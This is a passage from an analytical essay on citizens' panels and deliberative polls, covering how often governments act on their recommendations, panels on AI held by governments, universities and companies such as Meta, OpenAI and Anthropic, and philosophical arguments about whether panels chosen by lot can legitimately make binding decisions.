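The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* lists 716 panels held by governments in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 panel members in total. Of the 148 held between 2021 and 2023, 60 dealt with the environment.

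The OECD's 2020 report *Catching the Deliberative Wave* had information on what governments did afterwards for only 55 of 289 panels. In 76% of those 55 cases, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. They had carried out all of them in 36% of cases and none in 11%.

These figures leave out 234 panels. The overall share of panels that saw more than half of their recommendations carried out could be anywhere from about 15%, if none of the missing panels did, to about 96%, if all of them did. It is probably below 76%, because an authority that ignored its panel has little reason to record that it did so.

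Even with complete records, it would be hard to measure how far governments acted on a panel's recommendations. A simple count treats a new leaflet as equal to a new tax, and includes things the government had already planned to do. Whoever does the counting also has to decide how long to wait. The New South Wales jury of 2001 supported refundable deposits on drinks containers, which the premier had reportedly ruled out in advance. The state introduced deposits in December 2017, under a different government. Counting after 20 years instead of two would change this recommendation from a failure to a success, though the jury may have had little to do with it.

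In *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), Joan Font and three colleagues followed 571 proposals from public participation exercises run by Spanish local authorities to see which survived. Proposals were less likely to succeed if they were expensive or challenged existing policy, and more likely if they had support inside the authority. The design of the exercise also mattered, but less than these features. Many of the exercises were not mini-publics, so the findings may not apply fully to panels chosen by lot. They do fit the French case, in which Macron rejected the dividend tax outright.

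### What went with real effect

The strength of a government's promise does not explain very well whether it acted. Macron made a sweeping promise and broke it, while Irish ministers promised the abortion assembly little more than a response and then held a referendum on its main conclusion.

It seems to matter more whether the panel gives a clear answer to a narrow question, and whether the person who made the promise can act on it quickly. South Korea's decision on the two reactors had both advantages. Moon needed no new law or agreement from another party, and anyone could see whether construction had restarted. The Japanese poll concerned a goal decades away, which several later governments would have had to pursue.

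Support from more than one party also helps. The Irish government could put abortion to a referendum because politicians from several parties were willing to back a change. In South Australia, Weatherill lost the Liberals' support, although his own royal commission had called bipartisan support essential. Japan's parties had no agreement to protect the phase-out when the government changed. In British Columbia, the legislature's unanimous support ensured that a referendum took place but could not guarantee its result.

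These are only a few cases, and governments chose which panels to make promises to. A president who can live with either answer risks little by promising to accept it. Moon wanted to stop the reactors, but he could finish them and still pursue the rest of his energy policy. A government that could not tolerate one of the possible answers would be more likely to avoid convening a panel, or to promise only to listen. That some governments kept their promises is therefore weak evidence of what others would do if a panel told them to give up something they considered essential.

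## What have citizens' panels on AI recommended, and who acted on it?

Governments, universities and AI companies have all asked ordinary people for their views on AI. Every exercise described here was advisory only, the first degree of authority. But several sponsors say their exercises have helped bring about a new law or a change to a product. Outsiders can rarely check these claims, because the sponsor is usually the only source.

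### Belgium's panel of 60 people

When Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in early 2024, its foreign ministry asked 60 Belgians how AI should develop in Europe. According to the presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers posted 16,200 invitations and 1,170 people (7.2%) volunteered. The organisers aimed half the invitations at socially and economically disadvantaged people, who volunteer less often, and reserved a third of the seats for people aged 16 to 25. Members met for three weekends and received €320 each.

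The organisers began by showing the members 15 uses of AI, in fields such as health, defence and recruitment. Experts from universities, business and government then answered the members' questions, and during the last weekend another group of experts criticised the draft report. The members chose which themes to discuss, so they had more control over the agenda than members of most panels do.

The organisers kept explanations of how AI works to a minimum because they thought the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". That is reasonable for a discussion of schools or working life, but if experts disagreed about whether a system was dangerous, members would have little basis for following the dispute. Even on this panel, one member abstained from a vote because he felt unable to take a full part in the debate.

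The panel approved nine "key messages" almost unanimously, including that AI should help people at work without replacing them, that humans should be involved throughout important decisions such as medical diagnoses, and that the EU should take the lead in seeking global agreements on AI. In more specific supporting ideas, the panel suggested that the EU should be able to inspect the data used to train AI models, and to force companies to withdraw a system from the European market if they misused it or broke European rules.

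It is hard to say what would count as acting on most of this. The organisers feared that technical proposals would soon be outdated, so they encouraged members to describe how AI might develop instead of recommending what the EU should do. Agreeing with "help people without replacing them" therefore would not require an official to change anything.

The panel also reported late, after the EU had finished negotiating the AI Act, its main law on AI. Press Club Brussels noted that members were worried about deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) and AI's effect on the environment, and that EU policy did not deal sufficiently with either. A panel held a year earlier could have raised both concerns before the text was settled.

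The members presented their report in Brussels on 25 May 2024 to an audience that included Belgian and European politicians and technology companies, according to AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event* (2024). Some of the audience responded at the event. The members had asked decision-makers in their introduction to follow up the panel's work, which suggests that nobody had promised to do more than listen.

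The panel changed its members' attitudes more clearly than it changed policy. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, although the members warned in their report of a threat to many professions. There was no control group, and the members saw 15 demonstrations of useful products, which may have improved their attitudes toward AI regardless of the discussions that followed.

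### A Swiss assembly run by an AI centre

In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a four-day citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers sent a survey to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing and able to attend. A weighted lottery picked 40 of them, with targets for age, sex, education and political position. This reduced the share with a university-level education from 49% of the volunteers to 38% of the assembly.

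The members wrote 20 proposals, some addressed to politicians and others to society in general. They asked for a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted a label for work made by humans and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work.

The assembly also proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. EPFL's AI centre had organised the assembly and co-funded it with a foundation, and an EPFL professor had given the introductory lecture. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may well have wanted more research funding anyway. In the survey, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Still, the proposal would be more convincing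 if the assembly's organiser did not stand to benefit from it.

The survey also shows that a panel's priorities can differ from the worries people express beforehand. About 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. When asked to choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, they gave 21% of their choices to preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, nearly the same share as ethical guidelines and transparency but much less than the protection of personal data.

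None of the 20 proposals deals directly with loss of control. The assembly came closest in its preamble, where it calls AI a "good servant, bad master" and asks for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. Members may have decided that jobs, copyright and cybercrime were more urgent. They may also have lacked material on the subject. The introductory lecture covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects, and two members of parliament then discussed topics such as data security and regulation. The survey is also only a rough guide to public opinion, since about 90% of the people invited did not answer it.

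No public authority had commissioned the assembly, so none had to respond to it. EPFL's page on the event, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, calls the report a "compass for policymakers and civil society alike". The organisers planned to publicise the proposals and look for ways to bring them into later debates.

### Did Taiwan's assembly produce a law?

The most ambitious claim that a panel on AI influenced policy comes from Taiwan. On 23 March 2024 its Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online deliberative poll on how large internet platforms should use AI to deal with false information. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, and 447 people took part. They spent an afternoon in 44 small groups, and each group chose two questions for a panel of eight experts.

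Audrey Tang, digital minister at the time, later said that the assembly's ideas became law, that the law regulated advertisements only two months after the assembly, and that deepfake investment scams were down by more than 94% throughout 2025. If the assembly caused all this, it would be among the most effective mini-publics.

The dates support a more modest account of the assembly's influence. Officials were already working on fraud when the text messages went out. According to Taiwan's Ministry of Justice, the cabinet had drawn up an anti-fraud strategy in July 2022 and strengthened it in May 2023. It approved a bill on 9 May 2024, about seven weeks after the assembly met. Parliament passed the bill on 12 July, as Tseng and Yang report in *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*, and it took effect on 31 July. Tang's figure of two months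 therefore fits the cabinet's approval of the bill better than its passage into law.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* is more cautious than Tang, saying only that feedback from the public and from AI companies "aligns with" the draft law, which required advertisers to disclose deepfakes of people. Participants had supported a similar measure, with about 90% wanting platforms to make users label AI-generated content. But about 92% had wanted this before the discussion began, so an ordinary survey would have given ministers the same answer.

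The assembly may still have helped, because it gave ministers evidence of public support when they were about to impose new duties on very large foreign companies. On 17 April the ministry discussed the results with several of those companies, which said they were willing to submit their AI models to a government evaluation centre. If the figures are right, the fall in scams is good evidence that the law works, but it doesn't show whether the law came from the assembly.

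Before the discussion, about 83% of participants wanted to require platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content. Afterwards only 56% did, a change that an ordinary survey could not have shown. Support for most other proposals fell by a few points, so the discussion seems to have made people more aware of the drawbacks of regulation without turning them against it.

The poll was less successful at settling its first question, which asked whether to strengthen self-regulation by platforms or supervision by the government. Of the participants, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for the integrity of information, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71.5% must therefore have agreed with both statements (85.3 + 86.2 − 100), although platforms and the government can hardly both bear primary responsibility. Requiring participants to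 choose between the two, or to write a joint text, might have exposed the conflict.

The participants also matched the population less closely than Tang has suggested. Tang lists education among the matched traits, but the ministry reported selecting participants by sex, age and place of residence. About 88% had a college degree or higher, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for their work. The group was probably better prepared than most people to discuss AI online, and less likely to include the people most vulnerable to online fraud.

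### Panels in Britain, the United States and the EU

Britain's People's Panel on AI met in November 2023, when the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have more say over how organisations use data, organised the panel with support from the Mozilla Foundation and others. The panel's 11 members attended the AI Fringe, a series of public events held alongside the summit. Their recommendations included a global body to govern AI and a central role for citizens in how Britain governs it.

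The panel had no formal link to the summit, so it had to rely on publicity. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023), published about two weeks after the summit, listed one item in its section on the panel's "ripples", a mention in a charity's account of an event about AI and climate change. Two weeks is too short to judge influence, but most of the attention from the summit had already passed.

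A smaller project in Greater Manchester put its members much closer to the people who could act on their advice. Manchester Metropolitan University recruited nine people at public events in Salford and Stockport, rather than at random, because it wanted to involve communities that usually have little say in technology. After two days of training, the panel intensively questioned businesses and researchers who presented their AI products or ideas. The questioning resembled the cross-examination at a Danish consensus conference, but these witnesses could change what they were making in response.

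In October 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held a deliberative poll on Colorado's law on automated decisions in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. The control groups make the poll a better test of how discussion affects opinions than the Belgian panel. The poll covered algorithms that predict things about people, such as how well an applicant would do a job, but not the generative systems behind chatbots.

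No national government appears to have held a citizens' assembly on AI in 2026. In Edinburgh that spring, 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public spent a day discussing AI policy. They were chosen for their involvement in the subject, so the event was not a mini-public. The event's report recommended that the UK government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

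The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a regular format for consulting citizens, in which about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states meet for three sessions and then give it recommendations. It used this format in 2023 for virtual worlds (shared three-dimensional online environments) and in 2026 for "democratic resilience". The second panel finished on 22 November 2026 and handed 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* lists AI among about ten topics, alongside social media, civic education and preparing for crises. The panel had three months to cover them all, so it could not have examined AI in much depth.

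A regional assembly in Brussels has a narrower subject, responsible and sustainable digital technology. About 65 residents are meeting in autumn 2026 to advise the regional government on it, as Hannaert (2026) reports in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*. The assembly emphasizes energy and raw materials because it is the region's fourth citizens' assembly on climate.

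### Companies that consult the public

AI companies can act on a panel's advice faster than a government can, because they can change a product without anyone's approval. The companies also write the questions and decide which answers to use. In some of the main exercises, people discussed the subject and questioned experts, while in the others they gave their opinions individually.

| Exercise | People | What they did | What changed, according to the company |
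|---|---|---|---|
| Meta on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Discussed the subject and questioned experts | How chatbots adapt to users and what they remember |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 in the United States | Voted on statements about how AI should behave, and added their own | One principle in the rules for a later model |
| OpenAI on model behaviour, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Ranked possible answers to users' requests | Some of the written rules for its models |
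| Six companies on AI agents, 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | Discussed the subject and questioned experts | No product change named |

Since 2022, Meta has worked with Stanford's laboratory on deliberative polls called Community Forums. Stanford publishes the results, and Meta says it uses them to "inform product and policy decisions".

The most specific example comes from the first forum, which was about the metaverse, Meta's name for its virtual worlds. Meta's *Community Forums* says the forum "played a direct role" in the addition of mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds and is optional for the creators of those worlds. Users can see the change, but only Meta can know how much the forum contributed to it.

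The claims about chatbots are broader and harder to assess. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the results helped shape "some of the most foundational choices to date" in the company's chatbot design. Its example is that participants wanted to control how a chatbot adapts to them and to know what data it uses. Many companies would offer such controls without a forum, if only to satisfy regulators. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) also reports that most participants would accept human-like chatbots if people were informed, and that discussion moved opinion by up to 20.5% on some questions.

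The wording of the questions limited what participants could object to. In October 2024 Meta consulted 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists one guiding question as "How should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences to users?" (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for its user, such as booking a trip.) This question presupposes that agents should provide such experiences. Meta concluded that the public in these countries supported "a vision for personalized AI", which was also what it planned to build. The forum had a control group of 1,033 people, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), which allows changes of opinion to be measured properly but cannot correct for a leading question, since the control group answers the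 same one.

Meta has since accepted some obligations towards its participants. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* says that Meta will publish more about how it uses the results, and that Stanford will hold calls with past participants to tell them what became of their advice. This is a step towards the second degree of authority, a duty to respond. But the commitment is effectively voluntary, and Meta can choose which results to report on.

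In November 2025 Meta joined Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI developer Cohere in a forum on AI agents, which Stanford again organised. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that civil society groups and academics checked the briefing for balance and that some also answered participants' questions. Participants were happy to let agents do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action.

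A developer could follow that advice by building in such an approval step, and outsiders could check whether it had. Yet Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated four months later, lists the findings without naming a product that changed. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities, which implies that it saw no need to change them. The six companies did not include Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which had the most capable models at the end of 2026. Stanford has said that more companies will join the 2026 forum.

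### Asking for opinions without a discussion

In 2023 OpenAI gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. Both findings are a problem for a company that wants to consult the public through quick online surveys. OpenAI then set up a team to build public input into its models.

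That team's main exercise dealt with the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people each looked at between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec, talk to one another or question experts. OpenAI then used an AI model to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and compared the results with the participants' rankings. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the two agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

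OpenAI's staff and an AI model turned these disagreements into proposed changes. The company's internal reviewers accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not asked participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant, and that heavy use of automation might make the results less legitimate.

One of OpenAI's reasons for caution is a good argument for letting people deliberate. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a single piece of political persuasion may look harmless, but someone could use the same model to produce millions, each aimed at a particular voter. OpenAI's reviewers considered this danger, which the participants had no occasion to do, and the company decided for them whether it justified stricter rules. A lay panel could have heard experts explain the problem and then made that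 decision itself.

Anthropic's exercise had a similar design. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to have about 1,000 people write a public "constitution", a list of principles for training an AI model. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* presents it as an attempt to capture the public's collective wisdom and values. The participants voted on one another's statements online, but did not meet or hear from experts. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. It later drew on the exercise when it added only one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, a widely used model it released in 2024.

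OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their rules in response to public input, while most of the panels with expert witnesses can't point to a similar result. This may be because the companies asked about documents they were already revising, so they could use the answers in their revisions. The Belgian and Swiss panels produced more considered advice but then had to find someone willing to use it.

### Did anyone ask about catastrophic risk?

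None of these organisers made catastrophic risk the subject of its panel or asked whether companies should build frontier AI models at all. The companies asked how chatbots and agents should treat their users. Only one guiding question was about who should be in charge. At a forum in November 2025, Meta asked 550 people who should decide the rules for wearable devices such as smart glasses.

A few panels came close to questions about stopping a system. In Taiwan, 83.5% of participants wanted the government to suspend AI systems that broke information integrity standards until the systems were reviewed and corrected. The Belgian panel wanted the EU to be able to remove systems from the market. Both powers would apply to products already in use, after something had gone wrong. The Manchester panel could question a business about an idea it had not yet built, but only at the level of a single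 product.

The Belgian members were free to raise larger dangers, and one did so in a poem for the report's introduction, which compared AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom and concluded that "the genie is out of the bottle". The panel as a whole asked for global agreements on AI, citing those on nuclear weapons and landmines as precedents. But it also worried that such agreements might slow European developers and help their competitors, and it wanted Europe to keep developing AI quickly. Its members had heard very little about how the technology works, so their views are weak evidence of what a panel would say after hearing the case for and against building more powerful systems.

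OpenAI's consultation was the most closely tied to the rules of a company that builds AI systems, but OpenAI warned that public input was less likely to change higher-priority rules in its Model Spec. The public therefore had the least influence over the highest-priority rules, which neither users nor businesses building on OpenAI's models can override. These include the restrictions on the most dangerous uses, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

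## Can a panel chosen by lot legitimately decide for everyone else?

In effect, 471 South Koreans decided whether their country would finish two nuclear reactors, but they could do so only because the president kept his promise to follow their verdict. Philosophers disagree about whether a group chosen by lot could ever have a right to make binding decisions, which other people ought to respect even when they think the decisions are mistaken.

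### What the public would think if it knew more

Robert Dahl, an American political theorist, made an early and influential case for panels chosen by lot in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He imagined a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand randomly selected citizens studying one issue for about a year and then announcing their choice. In the passage that Goodin and Dryzek quote, members hold hearings, commission research and consult a committee of scholars. One minipopulus could set the agenda, and others could take one major issue each. Dahl thought such a group would reach the same verdict as the whole people would with the best available knowledge, and that its authority would therefore come from democracy itself.

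Fishkin similarly argues that if the random sample of people in a deliberative poll change their minds because of what they learn, the population would probably have changed in the same way, given the same opportunity.

A panel's decision could be a poor prediction of what the public would choose if it understood the issue, because the turnout was unrepresentative or the witnesses were badly chosen. But even a perfect prediction would not give the panel a right to decide. A surgeon may be certain that a patient would consent to an operation if she understood it, but if the patient is awake, the surgeon still has to explain it and ask her. A government can likewise put a question to voters, although most of them will give it far less attention than a panel would.

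Dahl and Fishkin both acknowledged this gap. Dahl wanted the minipopulus to complement legislatures, not replace them. Fishkin wrote that a sample of several hundred people speaking for a nation is different from all citizens speaking for themselves. The philosopher Cristina Lafont opens her case against binding panels with that remark in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017).

### Landemore on diversity and equal chances

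Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, would give panels real legislative power. In *Democratic Reason* (2013) she argues that people who think about a problem in different ways can do better together than abler people who think alike. She draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, including a result about groups that estimate a number. If *s* is one member's estimate, *c* is the average of all *n* estimates and *θ* is the true value, then

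$$(c-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-c)^2$$

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the true value is 10 and three experts estimate 18, 20 and 22. Their average, 20, is off by 10. Three lay people estimate 0, 10 and 26, and their average, 12, is off by only 2. The lay people's average squared error is larger than the experts' (119 against 103), but their errors partly cancel out.

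The equation is always true, so it is not evidence that real panels benefit in this way. If the three lay people had all read the same misleading briefing and guessed 24, 26 and 28, their average would be wrong by 16. Members of a real panel share a briefing and witnesses, which can make their mistakes more alike. The equation also applies only when there is a correct answer, and a question about how much danger to accept may not have one.

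Landemore's argument from equality avoids this problem. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she objects that elections favour people who are ambitious, confident and well connected, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance of holding power. If membership rotates, citizens take turns governing and being governed. She also expects a majority of citizens to authorise the system as a whole, because she does not think equal access is enough to make a panel legitimate.

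That extra condition is necessary because a lottery to choose a king would also give everyone the same chance. In a country with 40 million adults, a new assembly of 150 people every year would give each adult only about a 1 in 4,400 chance of serving over 60 years. Nearly everyone would be governed all their lives without ever serving, so equal chances alone are not enough to justify the assembly's authority. An assembly is better than a randomly chosen king mainly because its members disagree and have to convince one another.

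### Guerrero's case against elections

In *Against Elections* (2014), Alexander Guerrero starts from a criticism of elected legislatures. He argues that voters can hold politicians to account only if they know what those politicians are doing and whether it works. On most subjects voters know very little, while the affected industries know a great deal and have money to spend, so politicians have good reason to please the industries.

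He would divide lawmaking among many legislatures, each covering a single subject, such as farming or transport, and each with 300 members chosen by lot. Members would serve three-year terms, with a third replaced each year. They would first learn from experts, then consult the public and pass laws.

Members chosen by lot have no election campaigns for a company to fund, and the company can't know in advance who will be chosen. But it would have three years to influence the members once they were in office, and it could try to influence the choice of experts. That choice can be a problem even without bribery, as in France in 1998, when the organisers let only scientists testify. Dividing the work by subject causes another problem, because some other body has to decide how much money the health legislature gets for hospitals and how much the transport legislature gets for railways.

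Guerrero's argument is also comparative, so its strength varies by country. It is strongest where wealthy interests control elected politicians, and much weaker where voters know roughly what their government is doing and vote it out when it does badly.

### Lafont's objection: blind deference

Supporters often describe panels as both a mirror and a filter. The panel mirrors the population because its members are a cross-section of it, and discussion filters out ignorance and prejudice. Lafont argues that neither feature can justify binding power, and that discussion makes the panel a worse mirror because it changes members' views.

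If better decisions justify a panel's power, its supporters have to show that a cross-section of the population decides better than any other group. Lafont thinks this is very unlikely. Adding foreign experts might improve the decisions, and so might excluding biased people, as courts do when they select jurors. She also asks why anyone should be allowed to vote in an election if uninformed opinion deserves no special weight.

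If a panel's power is justified by its members' resemblance to the public, that justification weakens as they learn. The members begin with the same views as everyone else, but organisers convene a panel because they expect those views to change. Lafont calls it "a clear case of usurpation" for the members to claim afterwards that they speak for the people.

The members also disagree among themselves after hearing the same evidence, so outsiders can't assume that they themselves would have joined the majority. In South Korea, 59.5% of members voted to finish the reactors. Someone who knew only that result would have to allow for a roughly 40% chance that they would have disagreed with the majority after hearing the evidence. Lafont compares this to advice from campaign groups. People who trust Oxfam's recommendations on poverty can't also trust the opposite recommendations from the Chamber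 of Commerce, so they need to know which side the panel took. If they read its reasons and agree, they are trusting their own judgement and not the panel's, but if they obey without doing so, they are deferring blindly.

Defenders of lotteries reply that the public need not defer blindly to a panel. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) proposes pairing a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one, so that the public could scrutinise any law before the elected chamber voted on it. This would help, but the panel would no longer decide alone. Replying to critics in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont distinguishes political, reflective and informational kinds of blind deference. If a panel publishes its evidence, people can see what it is doing but still have no means to stop it.

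Deferring to a panel can also be sensible. Someone might watch several panels at work and decide to trust them on food safety but not on abortion. Such trust is a good reason to take a panel's advice, but a weaker defence of binding decisions, which apply equally to people who have thought about it and decided not to trust the panel.

Part of Lafont's argument would also count against parliaments. Their members learn things that voters don't know, and every law they pass has opponents. But voters choose their representatives and can remove them, so her case against binding panels depends heavily on accountability.

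Lafont does support advisory panels. If most members come to share an opinion that is unpopular with the wider public, people who already hold it can cite the panel to argue that others would agree after hearing the evidence. She wants such results to restart public debate and opposes using them to avoid it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit worries that after one horrific crime, politicians can win votes by demanding harsher sentences that do more harm than good. He would hand sentencing policy to a commission that included experts and a representative sample of citizens. Lafont replies that this leaves the rest of the public as easy to inflame as before. In Europe, she says, politicians could not easily revive the death penalty because an overwhelming majority has rejected it.

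Yet France abolished the death penalty in 1981, when polls showed that most people still supported it. Public opinion turned against it only later, so a government does not always have to persuade the public first. But unlike a panel chosen by lot, the politicians who abolished it could claim authority from an election they had won a few months earlier, after their presidential candidate had openly opposed executions.

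### Nobody elected them

Politicians make the same complaint more bluntly. *The Perception of the Legitimacy of Citizens' Assemblies in Deeply Divided Places?* (Garry, Pow and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 43 of the 108 members of Northern Ireland's legislature. One dismissed a citizens' assembly with binding powers as "an unelected body" and "absolute nonsense". None of the 43 wanted a citizens' assembly to make final decisions, compared with 23% of the public, but 61% of each group would let one make recommendations for politicians to consider.

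Being unelected does not by itself disqualify anyone from holding power. Unelected judges and central bankers make important decisions, and juries can send people to prison. But most of them work under laws that an elected legislature wrote and can change, and higher courts can overturn many of their decisions. A panel that made laws would have much more freedom.

A legislature could authorise a panel, as British Columbia's did. This is a good answer to anyone who asks who gave the members their power, especially if the legislature limits the panel to one subject and can take the power back. It is less convincing to people who also oppose the legislature, but the same is true of anything a legislature does.

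Removal is harder to arrange. Members of most panels serve for one task and then leave, so the threat of losing their seats would mean little to them. Guerrero and Pettit see an advantage in this, because members have no reason to flatter voters or donors. The drawback is that voters have nobody to dismiss when a decision goes badly. They might punish the government that convened the panel, but ministers could say the decision was not theirs.

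### Between experts and politicians

Some philosophers object instead that panel members know too little. Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) defends epistocracy, in which people who know more rule or have extra political power. He compares voters to jurors. A jury that ignored the evidence or did not understand the charge would have no right to convict the defendant. Voters also impose serious consequences on other people, so Brennan thinks those people have a right to competent decisions.

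Brennan considers remedies such as extra votes for people who pass a test of political knowledge, or a council of well-informed citizens that could veto laws. He also discusses Claudio López-Guerra's scheme in which only a randomly chosen group could vote, after preparing for it. This group would resemble a very large lay panel. Brennan's principle therefore allows people to be chosen by lot, provided they learn enough. It is doubtful that a few weekends would be enough for a highly technical subject, and the quizzes researchers have given panels are too easy to settle the matter.

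David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) contains the best-known reply to epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others but denies that this entitles them to rule. He thinks political power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. Giving extra votes to people who pass a test of knowledge could also make decisions worse, if educated people pass more often and share a bias that nobody has noticed.

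Estlund does not think fairness is enough either, since tossing a coin is perfectly fair. In his view, a democratic procedure must also tend to reach better decisions than chance would.

A lay panel can answer Estlund's objection better than a council of experts can. People don't have to accept that the members were wiser than other citizens when they were chosen, only that most people would learn something from the same evidence. But after studying that evidence, the panel still claims to know more than the public. For this reason Lafont, following John Parkinson, says that members who have studied a subject become more like experts than like ordinary citizens.

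| | Experts | Lay panel | Elected politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they understand the subject? | Yes | Better than most voters, but less well than specialists | Varies; staff advise them |
| Do they share the public's range of values? | Not necessarily | Roughly, if the selection works | Partly, through parties |
| Do they depend on donors or votes? | Rarely, but some depend on employers or grants | No | Yes |
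| Can voters remove them? | No | No | Yes |

A panel is most useful for questions that depend on values as well as facts, because its members can weigh both without worrying about the next election. Making the result binding adds little to the quality of the judgement and removes the control voters have when politicians decide. The case for a binding decision is strongest when politicians have a conflict of interest, as they do when they design the voting system that elects them.

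### Do people accept decisions that go against them?

Political scientists often use "legitimacy" to mean that people think a decision was fair and are willing to accept it. They can measure this, but it is different from a right to decide. People may accept the result of a rigged election because they don't know about the fraud, or reject an honest one because they lost. Still, a decision that many people refuse to accept will be difficult to enforce.

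The most useful experiments study people who dislike the outcome, because those who get what they want rarely complain about the procedure. Garry and colleagues asked a representative sample of 2,015 people in Northern Ireland whether they supported a law to protect the Irish language, an issue that had helped to paralyse the region's government. They then told each person to imagine that the decision had gone against their preference and had been made by one of six methods, including a citizens' assembly, a referendum and talks between the parties.

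In the assembly group, 75% said they would accept the decision, about the same as for most of the other methods. The figure for a referendum was 94%. The gap was widest among people with strong unionist or nationalist views, of whom 42% would accept the assembly's decision and 92% the referendum's, compared with 82% and 94% of moderates. Acceptance of the assembly's decision was therefore lowest among the people most likely to resist it. The researchers used a lenient test, counting people as accepting a decision unless they found it "impossible to accept".

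Most experiments use panels that only advise. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 people in Ireland about a proposal to pay every adult €200 a week. Participants read that either parliament or voters had made a final decision that went against them, then rated from 0 to 10 how fair it was and how willing they were to accept it. In two thirds of the cases, a citizens' assembly had first made a recommendation.

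| Feature of the process | Effect on fairness | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly's recommendation was followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| An assembly's recommendation was overruled | +0.45 | +0.14 (may be chance) |
| Voters decided, instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

The benefit of an assembly came mainly from people with little trust in politicians. It made no clear difference whether parliament or the voters had overruled the assembly.

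The experiment can't quite establish that people reward governments for obeying panels, though the figures might suggest it. Every participant faced a decision they opposed, so the assembly had always opposed the participant's view when the government followed its advice, and had always shared that view when the government overruled it. People may have accepted defeat more easily in the first case because a group of ordinary citizens had also rejected their view.

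### Does it matter whether the members resemble them?

*Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people supported panels more when they saw the members as similar to themselves. In *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, Germann used an experiment to test more directly whether a panel's make-up matters. Another 1,308 people in Ireland were given the same proposal and again told they had lost. This time parliament always made the final decision, and the assembly's membership varied.

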